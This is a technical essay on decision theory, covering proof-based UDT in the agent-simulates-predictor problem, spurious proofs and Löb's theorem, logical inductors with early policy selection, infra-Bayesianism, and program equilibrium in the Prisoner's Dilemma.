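### The same problem with the roles swapped

Now suppose the agent searches Peano Arithmetic without limit, while the Predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N characters. This time the lemma applies to the Predictor, because its search is the one that must stop. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove what the Predictor does, and the agent can find that proof. This is the formal counterpart of simulating the Predictor.

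ZFC can follow the consequences:

1. Suppose the box is full. Then Peano Arithmetic proves that it is full, and so proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent therefore stops at the first outcome on its list, with an action that it has proved to yield $1,001,000. Peano Arithmetic is sound, so the action really does yield that much, and only taking both boxes can.
2. Suppose the box is empty. Then Peano Arithmetic proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. The agent stops with an action that yields at least $1,000, and with an empty box only taking both can do that.

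So the agent takes both boxes in either case. The argument is short, and the Predictor finds it when N is large enough. The Predictor then forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has the stronger axioms | ZFC, up to N characters | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
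| Agent has the longer search | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, up to N characters | Two boxes, $1,000 |

The agent follows the same rule in both cases but knows different things about the Predictor. In the first case, the Predictor's search is too long for the agent to work out the forecast, but the agent can prove that the forecast will be right. It can therefore prove that the box will be full if it takes one box and empty if it takes two. In the second case, the agent can work out the forecast and so prove what the box contains, whatever it goes on to do. It is then trivial to prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The agent also can't prove that the forecast will be right, since that would take confidence in ZFC, which Peano Arithmetic doesn't supply.

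A longer search therefore loses the agent the million only in the fairly narrow case where it makes the forecast provable before the agent has chosen and the Predictor can foresee this. The Predictor's axioms let it predict an agent with far more computing power. According to the post author's comment under *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a statement can have a short proof in the Predictor's system and only a very long one in the agent's.

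A version with oracles removes the finite limit. The party with ZFC gets a halting oracle, so it can tell whether a ZFC proof of any length exists. The other party uses Peano Arithmetic with extra axioms, which are all the true statements of the form "all numbers pass this test", where a program can carry out the test on each number. Searching that system requires a second-level oracle, which answers questions about programs that use a halting oracle. The lemma still holds, because the system has every true statement of this form as an axiom and can disprove any false one by using simple arithmetic to confirm a counterexample. The behavior of a party with a halting oracle can be expressed as a combination of such statements, so the enlarged system settles it correctly, and ZFC proves that it does. By the same two arguments as before, the agent with ZFC one-boxes and the agent with the second-level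 oracle two-boxes.

### Is the losing agent making a mistake?

Taking both boxes may be reasonable for the agent that uses Peano Arithmetic. It cannot prove that ZFC, the Predictor's system, is consistent, so it cannot rule out that ZFC proves falsehoods. In that case, the forecast would not reliably match what the agent does. The agent therefore has no reason to believe the Predictor is accurate, and so no reason to give up the $1,000.

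The reply is that the agent's conclusions are still lopsided. It proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" but not "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000", because it would act on the second proof and find the box empty. One might expect it to prove neither statement if it were merely unsure about the Predictor, or both if the trouble were just that a proof system can derive anything about an action that won't happen. I think the reply is right that ignorance of the Predictor's accuracy doesn't explain why the agent proves only the first.

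Giving the agent matching confidence in the Predictor's axioms would not help, because two consistent systems of this kind cannot each prove the other consistent. Suppose two such systems, S and T, did. If S were inconsistent, T could prove that S is inconsistent. T also proves that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too. S can prove this implication, and since S also proves T consistent, it proves itself consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system does that. One party must therefore have the weaker axioms, and it seems a little unfair that the agent loses whenever it is that party.

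Giving the agent and the Predictor the same axioms doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose both can use Peano Arithmetic without limit, and the Predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes. If the agent looks for a proof about one-boxing before one about two-boxing at each outcome, it finds no usable proof and takes its default action. The Predictor finds no proof that the agent one-boxes, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to two-box and nothing if its default is to one-box.

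A Predictor that searches only for proofs of one-boxing makes the problem definite, since it settles what happens when the search fails. But the swapped case doesn't change, because ZFC still proves that the agent takes both boxes, so there is no proof of one-boxing to find. To win against such a Predictor, the agent would have to limit its own search in the same way, taking one box if it proves that the box is full and both otherwise. If the two use the same system, this works for the same reason that two copies of FairBot cooperate. Proof-based UDT can't follow that rule, because once it has proved that the box is full, it can also prove that taking both boxes pays more.

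### Proofs about actions the agent never takes

In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so a system that refutes p can also prove "if p then q" for every q. This is a problem for an agent that compares actions by proving what would follow from each. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it can also prove both that the action yields a million dollars and that it yields nothing. Slepnev and others call such proofs spurious. They are valid, but they have nothing to do with what the action would bring about.

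Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always returns Low. The payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Proof-based UDT can take any program's code as input and report that program's best policy, so it can be run on this one. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that the program doesn't return Med. It therefore also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3", so UDT reports Med as the best policy if its search tries Med before High.

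Spurious proofs do more harm when an agent reasons about itself, because acting on one can make it true. Suppose an agent may take $5 or $10. It looks for one proof of a payoff for each action, then takes the action with the higher figure. Benson-Tilsen shows how it can end up with the $5:

1. The agent finds the genuine proof that taking the $5 yields 5.
2. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent takes the $5. Then it proves that the agent does not take the $10, and so it proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0".
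3. Suppose also that the agent's search reaches this proof before the genuine one. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. So Peano Arithmetic proves: "if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5".
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves a statement of this form also proves its second half. Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes it.

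Step 3 works only if Peano Arithmetic can prove the order in which the agent searches. Otherwise, the same argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, which would be a contradiction. So the danger comes from the agent's ability to prove its own search order.

Someone could also exploit spurious proofs on purpose. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The other program can supply a valid proof that $5 is the best the agent can do, and the agent then takes $5 when $10 was available. The same mistake can happen by accident. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof gets longer with the calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it and stay short. An agent that looks first where it expects short proofs may then find the spurious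 one.

### Why best-first search is safer

Proof-based UDT avoids the $5 trap because it first looks for a proof that either action yields 10. It finds one for taking the $10 and acts on it before considering an outcome of nothing, so a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing cannot deter it.

If its proof system is sound, an agent that acts on a proof of a high payoff will get that payoff. Suppose the agent proves that if it takes some action, it gets 10, and then takes that action. The "if" part of the statement is now true, so the agent gets 10. If the proof were spurious, the agent's choice would make the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system. *Always Low* lacks this protection because the program that runs the search is different from the program under study. Recommending Med doesn't make the other program return Med, so no contradiction arises.

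Soares and Fallenstein, following Benson-Tilsen, slightly overstate the result when they say that Peano Arithmetic then cannot prove of any policy that the agent won't select it. If the agent tries the $10 first, Peano Arithmetic proves that the search succeeds at once, and hence that the agent doesn't take the $5. Spurious proofs about the $5 exist, but the agent stops before it can use them. The agent is still guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the best it can prove for any action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* spells out this guarantee for a version of the algorithm in provability logic.

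Vladimir Nesov had earlier proposed a more drastic remedy, called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its system proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. A sound system therefore has no such proofs. *A model of UDT without proof limits* adapts the rule to an agent with no oracle. The agent finds a proof for each action, the longest having length L, then searches all proofs of up to about 10^L characters for one that rules out an action. This protects it unless the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one.

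Benson-Tilsen shows that best-first search has the same effect as playing chicken. His agent has an oracle and tries possible payoffs for each action in some order, keeping the first one it can prove. Leaving ties aside, it misses the $10 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 action is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 action. If one knows only the list of possible payoffs, the only order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest payoff for every action. He doesn't much like this conclusion, because the agent wins by sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the chicken rule if it could edit its own code.

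### Where the protection runs out

The guarantee covers only what the agent can prove. Soares and Fallenstein note that this excludes worlds involving chance, where no action provably leads to a given outcome, and worlds with other agents who are searching for proofs about this one. For any fixed formal system, someone can also build a problem in which an agent using that system fails, even though the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. An agent using a strong enough system will solve that problem but fail on another one built for its own system.

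Even an agent that can prove everything relevant may do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. As with the boxes, the agent proves what the other party does and then treats it as fixed.

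Proof search therefore does not solve UDT's old problem of how to suppose that a program returned something it does not return. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls such a supposition "counterpossible" because it is logically impossible as well as counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that provable implication is the right tool. They ask what it could mean for *always Low* to have chosen High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

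Ruling out proofs that the agent won't act does not solve this. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano Arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then Peano Arithmetic has that proof and can also prove that the agent takes action 1, so it proves that the payoff is 10 and therefore that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it is then inconsistent, and action 1 yields 0. So Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" without proving that the agent won't take action 1. Yet Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would have yielded 10.

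Probabilities bring the difficulty back in another form. An agent that is certain it won't take an action would have to condition on an event of probability zero, as EDT does. One might let the agent slip now and then, so that every action has some chance of happening. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent and the Predictor's copy of it each do the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time. If they always slip together, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If they slip independently, a slip by the agent says nothing about the copy:

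| | Agent intends one box | Agent intends two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff given one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected payoff given two boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever the agent intends, as it does under CDT. The slips give the right result only if someone has arranged for the agent and its copy to slip together, and that requires knowing which parts of the world are copies of the agent.

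## Can an agent gain by choosing before it works out the prediction?

An agent that can work out its Predictor's forecast, by simulation or proof, loses the million because it already knows what is in the box when it chooses. It could try to avoid this by committing to take one box before it works out the forecast. Whether this works depends on what the Predictor examined and whether the agent's decision theory allows the commitment.

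A CDT agent that can rewrite its code before the Predictor examines it will turn itself into a one-boxer. This causes the Predictor to fill the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Once the Predictor has copied the agent's code, rewriting it would cost the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing, so the agent doesn't do it. For the same reason, it won't turn itself into a cooperator after someone has copied its code.

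Soares and Fallenstein ask which rule a CDT agent would adopt if it could choose any rule at some time t. From then on, the modified agent would choose whatever looked best according to the causal relations at t. It does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but badly in those that began earlier. This matters because anyone who has the agent's original code can put the agent in a problem that began before t.

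### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases it. With enough warning, the agent would commit to refusing before the researcher obtained its code, and the researcher would then make no demand.

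In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides, and the researcher works out from the original code whether it will. A CDT agent treats the researcher's model of it as a separate party that it cannot affect, so it sees four possible results:

| | Researcher's model commits to refusing | Researcher's model does not commit |
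|---|---|---|
| Agent commits to refusing | No virus, no loss | Virus, loses $150 million |
| Agent does not commit | No virus, no loss | Virus, loses $100 million |

By this reasoning, committing never helps and may cost $50 million, so the agent does not commit. The researcher predicts that and collects the money. If the agent is certain that the model would not commit, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the commitment for free.

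Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't help by itself, because a version of CDT that chooses policies still treats the researcher's model as fixed. UDT commits because it treats the model and the agent as running the same algorithm, so the agent loses nothing if both commit and $100 million if neither does.

Drescher's Predictor also reasons from the agent's original design. A CDT agent that cannot commit until after the Predictor has learned that design is therefore in the same position as the victim of retro-blackmail, and it will not commit to taking only one box.

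An agent's wish to commit in advance does not prove that its decision theory is inconsistent. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a commenter points to what philosophers call sophisticated choice, in which an agent foresees its later choices and plans around them. Such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, but it never abandons a plan. Wei Dai replies that one can instead test whether an agent free to adopt any decision theory would keep its own. The sophisticated agent seems to fail this test, because it would change itself into an agent that pays before the coin is tossed.

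In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that UDT passes a test of this kind if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so under that condition it is worth just as much. The condition fails for an agent whose code is too tangled for a weak Predictor to read, and that agent could gain by rewriting its code more simply.

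### Setting one's own calculations aside

Standard UDT chooses a policy without updating on the agent's observations, but it still updates on the agent's calculations, so it takes both boxes once it has run the Predictor. Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy as if the agent had not yet done some of those calculations either.

Choosing before calculating makes a difference in counterfactual mugging if a digit of pi replaces the coin. The forecaster asks for the $100 if the trillionth digit is odd. If the digit is even, the forecaster pays the $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half, so paying is the better policy, just as with the coin. An ordinary UDT agent that has calculated the digit and found it odd gives the even case zero probability, so it refuses to pay.

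To reason from such a standpoint, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet settled. A logical inductor provides these and improves them as it calculates. It works like a betting market in which programs trade bets on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. It sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, long before it can calculate a distant digit of pi, it gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%.

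Giving an agent a logical inductor is not enough to make it one-box. Suppose the agent runs the inductor for as long as it can, takes the act with the highest expected payoff, and occasionally tries another act as an experiment. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains why this agent learns to two-box over many rounds of agent simulates predictor. The weaker Predictor cannot foresee the rare experiments, so they do not affect what it puts in the box. The agent learns that the second box always adds $1,000, takes both boxes more and more often, and ends up with $1,000 a round. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar agent that learns to take $10 over $5, and so misses a large reward for being predicted to take the $5.

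### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes consulting the inductor twice. Let n be the number of stages for which the agent can run it before acting, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. If n is 1,000,000, its logarithm to base 2 is about 20. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n).
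2. It uses the beliefs at that stage to estimate the payoff of adopting each policy on a list. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate or, on rare occasions, one picked at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, feeds the resulting beliefs to the policy, and does what the policy returns.

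The estimates in step 2 are ordinary conditional expectations, as in EDT:

expected payoff of policy p = E at stage f(n) of (payoff | the agent adopts p)

At this stage the agent knows neither the prediction nor what it will do. It can therefore suppose that it adopts any policy on the list without contradicting anything it has worked out. It doesn't have to imagine that a finished calculation came out differently.

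The random picks stop the agent from dismissing an option it has never tried, as the agent that took $5 over $10 did. The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, most of the estimates will be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate will tend to be overrated by the inductor. Demski argues that slow growth prevents this, because a trader could then profit by betting against all the top-rated policies at once, which would bring their prices down.

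In the agent simulates predictor problem, suppose the agent can run the inductor to stage 1,000,000 but picks its policy at stage 20. The Predictor can run it to stage 1,000, and fills the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95% at that stage. It therefore has time to repeat the agent's first 20 stages and see which policy the agent adopts. At stage 20 the agent does not know the forecast, but it may have learned that the forecast follows its policy. If so, it expects $1,000,000 from a policy of taking only the opaque box whatever it later believes, and $1,000 from a policy of always taking both. It adopts the one-boxing policy and runs the inductor to stage 1,000,000. By then it knows that the opaque box is full, but it still takes only that box.

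The agent can do slightly better against this particular Predictor by one-boxing just over 95% of the time, as long as the Predictor cannot foresee when it will two-box. The Predictor still fills the box, so the agent earns about 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,050. If the Predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, any chance of two-boxing loses the agent more money than it gains, so the agent one-boxes every time.

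Demski's results concern what the agent and the Predictor converge to in the long run, as n increases over a sequence of problems. A small f(n) slows this convergence.

### Too early or too late

If the agent waited until stage 5,000 to pick its policy, it would already know the forecast and would pick two-boxing. If it picked at stage 2, its beliefs would be close to arbitrary, and so would the policy. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on which stage between these extremes to use. A policy can leave most decisions to the agent's later beliefs, which limits the harm from poor early ones, but the early beliefs still have to be good enough for the agent to judge when to do this.

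Sometimes an agent cannot choose early enough to gain. In one of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if its code shows that it will plant them. Planting is bad for the agent, but never having existed would be worse. The agent will plant if it picks its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If it already knows that it exists from its axioms or first sense data, even its earliest choice comes too late.

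Commenters on Demski's post suggest ways around the timing problem. Stuart Armstrong proposes checking for such problems at the very start and deciding immediately how to handle any that are found. Demski answers that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggests adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto replies that extra stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing but also give more power to the least informed stage.

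By 2025 Demski had a more precise idea of what a good rule would do. It would have the agent use a piece of information exactly when the forecaster takes that information as given. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. The agent is asked for $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails. If the forecaster considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the forecaster instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay.

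In agent simulates predictor, this standard would require the agent to set aside the forecast it computed while still using the rest of its mathematics. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to build such an agent, partly because it is unclear what counts as an "observation" when beliefs change through calculation alone. Counting the agent's whole set of beliefs as the observation is difficult because a statement listing all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any statement to which it currently assigns a probability. They describe a modified inductor, due to Sam Eisenstat, that deals with this size problem but leaves several others open.

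Better timing would not solve every problem. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving it with 0, if it crosses as one of its random experiments. Demski sketches why the agent will eventually refuse to cross:

1. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields 0. Then it will not choose to cross, so if it crosses, it must be experimenting.
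2. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield 0.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that crossing yields 0.

The agent eventually finds this proof for any f(n) that keeps growing. Paul Christiano doubts the argument and asks what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted to cross. Demski expects that trader to lose its money once the proof appears, but he had not checked the sketch in detail.

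### Two other routes

Asymptotic decision theory also uses a logical inductor, but it does not need random experiments. The agent starts with a finite list of models of its situation. Each model is a function that takes an agent as input and returns that agent's payoff. The agent discards any model that gives the wrong payoff when applied to the agent itself. It then picks the remaining model in which the best available strategy earns the most, and copies that strategy.

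The correct model of the agent-simulates-predictor problem feeds the chosen strategy to both the Predictor and the player. "Always take one box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000, so the agent one-boxes if it learns to rely on this model. But someone must first put a model on the list of models that already specifies how the prediction depends on the strategy. The other theories struggle to derive this dependence.

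The list must also be finite because the agent is optimistic. Suppose it had a separate model for every number n, in which the first n presses of a button give electric shocks and every later press pays out. After any number of shocks, some model would still predict that the next press will pay, so the agent would keep pressing.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggests that the theory's success and its problems both come from the agent's assumption that it can get whatever another agent gets by copying that agent's strategy. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If two such agents each drive straight, assuming that the other will respond by swerving, they crash. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* replies that after enough crashes, a model in which the other driver swerves would fail the accuracy test. It also offers a conjecture about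 how well these agents do in the long run, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) found that Chicken is a counterexample.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, assumes that an agent cannot model everything. An ordinary Bayesian agent weighs complete hypotheses, which assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy argued that an agent cannot have a complete hypothesis about an environment that predicts it, because that would lead to a paradox of self-reference. Her hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one might specify that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is zero and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. Formally, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which means the set includes every mixture of its members. The agent picks the policy that does best in the worst case the hypothesis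 allows.

On its own, worst-case reasoning recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since taking one box might yield nothing and taking both yields at least $1,000. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses the "Nirvana trick", which counts any case where the forecast is wrong as infinitely good. The worst case is then always one where the forecast is right, so taking one box guarantees $1,000,000, while taking both guarantees only $1,000. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* acknowledges that in this problem the agent behaves exactly like an EDT agent that rules out mistaken forecasts.

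The infra-Bayesian treatment of agent simulates predictor assumes many rounds. At the start of each round, the Predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs too computationally demanding for the Predictor to simulate, in which case the Predictor may leave the box empty. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis that the box will be full if it runs no such programs and takes one box. This hypothesis guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent may also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its state, but that alone guarantees only $1,000. A patient agent therefore settles on one-boxing and gains by leaving its extra computing power unused.

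| | What it assumes | One-boxes in agent simulates predictor? | Pays in counterfactual mugging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy selection | A stage when beliefs are sensible but the forecast is still unknown | Yes, if it picks its policy at such a stage | Yes, if it cannot yet compute the coin |
| Asymptotic decision theory | A finite list that includes the correct model, and prompt news of each payoff | Yes, if it learns to use that model | No |
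| Infra-Bayesianism | Many rounds, a patient agent, and a Predictor that can follow cheap programs | Yes, in the long run | Yes |

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* extends the treatment of repeated problems to transparent boxes, noisy forecasts and counterfactual mugging. The transparent-box problem remains difficult when the Predictor is perfectly accurate, because the agent's payoff can then depend on what it would do in a situation that never arises.

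### Does repetition change the right answer?

In repeated play, the strength of a CDT agent's reason to take one box depends on its patience. Suppose the Predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 in the next round. An agent that values a dollar next round at d dollars now gains by one-boxing if d is above 0.001. In the last round, it should take both boxes.

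On one view, nothing more needs explaining, since an agent that two-boxes because it cares little about later rounds, or because there are none, is getting what it wants. The agent also needs repeated experience to learn that the Predictor is accurate.

The opposing view is that patience doesn't matter, because a Predictor that can read code might forecast correctly in the first round, and an agent disposed to one-box would then get the million immediately. A known last round also causes a problem if the Predictor looks ahead. The Predictor expects two-boxing in that round and leaves the box empty whatever the agent did before. This removes the reason to one-box in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

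Defenders of the learning view ask how an agent meeting the Predictor for the first time could know that it is right, especially as the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast and do the opposite. The agent has no motive to do the opposite, but how it could know the Predictor is right is harder to explain. One suggestion is that the agent spend part of its thinking time on small practice problems, where it could learn that deciding early gives better results. This keeps the benefit of repetition without earlier rounds, but the agent still has to learn the lesson before it computes the forecast.

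Repeating the problem doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to one-box either. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each act and favour the act with the highest estimate. They proved in 2021 that such a learner can settle only on a policy whose acts are all optimal given that policy. If the Predictor responds to the policy and ignores occasional experiments, one-boxing is not such a policy, because a reliable one-boxer faces a full box and would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

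### Doubts about logical updatelessness

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai himself says he no longer knows whether UDT is on the right track. He lists several problems he had hoped someone would solve, and says it is unclear how to make even the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work. Kosoy replies that progress on infra-Bayesianism bears on these problems and supports the intuition behind UDT. She accepts that the problems are still open, and Dai is not persuaded that her approach is close to solving them.

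Soto argues that no general rule can settle which information an agent should let its actions depend on. Using more information helps the agent respond to its circumstances, but it can also let others exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees but replies that the earlier self still has to choose those reactions, using beliefs that may be badly wrong. Agents with different starting beliefs may also adopt conflicting policies, which can lead to races to commit first.

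A commenter proposes that an agent ignore observations but always use the results of its calculations, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Such an agent gives up the million in the agent-simulates-predictor problem unless it finds a way to commit beforehand, but the commenter thinks the loss is worth accepting because such cases seem rare. Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculating and observing, and adds that a commitment made before much thought may be a bad one.

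*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 forum post, objects that a logically updateless agent might follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The post favours an EDT agent that commits to policies using everything it knows at the time. In agent simulates predictor, such an agent could commit to taking one box before it finishes computing the Predictor's forecast, but not afterwards. It could do this even if the Predictor had already made the forecast, because its choice would still be evidence about what is in the box. The post concedes that this agent could also commit too early, since an agent free to rewrite itself might start making commitments as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing.

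## Why can readable source code make cooperation an equilibrium?

A CDT agent will commit to cooperating if it can do so before anyone examines its code. A program game gives every player that opportunity, because the players submit their programs before the programs read each other.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only her own. The Prisoner's Dilemma has just one, mutual defection. The program game keeps the same payoffs but changes what the players choose. Write p(q) for the action that program p returns when it reads program q, and u₁ for player 1's payoff in the base game. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1 gets

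U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(q), q(p))

and player 2's payoff has the same form. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if player 1 cannot get more by replacing p while q stays the same, and player 2 cannot get more by replacing q while p stays the same. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

Player 1's program, p, appears twice on the right-hand side. Replacing it can change both her own action and her opponent's, because q reads p. In the base game, a player who switches changes only her own action.

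The definition requires every program to return an action. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which introduced the term, ensures this by using a programming language without loops, and gives anyone who submits a faulty program a payoff worse than any in the base game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, allows any set of programs that all halt when they read one another, as long as it includes every program that plays one fixed action. These fixed programs preserve the base game's equilibria. If both players submit DefectBot, which ignores the other program's code, a player who switches can change only her own action and gains nothing, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones that readable code adds.

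Programs must respond to each other's code rather than directly to each other's actions, because otherwise there may be no consistent outcome. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of selling prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If each shop instead promises to undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement by $50, both sell at $450.

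### A program that recognises itself

CliqueBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for the simple text-comparing program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Against an opponent who submits CliqueBot, a player has these possibilities:

| Player submits | Player's action | CliqueBot's action | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | C | 2 |
| Another program, which cooperates | C | D | 0 |
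| Another program, which defects | D | D | 1 |

When both players submit CliqueBot, a player who switches to another program loses at least 1, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. Neither player can get the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, because defecting requires submitting a different text, and CliqueBot defects against any text that differs from its own.

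Several people found this program independently. The economist R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished paper in 1984. J. V. Howard published a version in BASIC in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's paper just before his own went to print. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, as did Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz traced it to John von Neumann's 1945 observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

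Howard wanted to make sense of a 1966 argument by Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport suggested that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and so choose alike, which leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only possible outcomes. Howard replaced the rational players with programs so he did not have to say what rationality requires. He took the idea of letting players recognise each other's type from the economist Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore himself thought cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

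Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot and five of DefectBot, in which each plays every other once. A DefectBot gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each DefectBot, for a total of 13. Even two CliqueBots among eight DefectBots would get 10 each against the DefectBots' 9, though a lone CliqueBot would only tie with them.

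### Punishing anyone who changes the text

Tennenholtz extended the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games. His theorem uses a player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she knows how they will play and responds as well as she can. With two players, player 1's minmax payoff is

v₁ = min over player 2's strategies s of (max over player 1's actions a of u₁(a, s))

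where a strategy may pick actions at random with fixed probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 2 cooperates with probability y. Player 1's best response is to defect, which gives her 3y + 1(1 − y) = 1 + 2y. Player 2 can push this down to 1 by always defecting, so the minmax payoff is 1.

The theorem covers every outcome that the players could reach in the base game by choosing independently, at random if they like. Such an outcome can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if every player gets at least her minmax payoff. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after an older one about games that the same players repeat. In a repeated game, players punish defection in later rounds. Tennenholtz's programs punish a change in the text, so one round is enough:

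1. The text lists each player's part in the agreed outcome. For every pair of players, it also lists what one should play to hold the other to her minmax payoff.
2. The program compares each other player's text with its own.
3. If it finds a text that differs, it plays the listed punishment against the player who submitted it.
4. If all the texts match, it plays its own player's part.

All the players submit the same text even when their parts differ, because the program looks up which player it is acting for.

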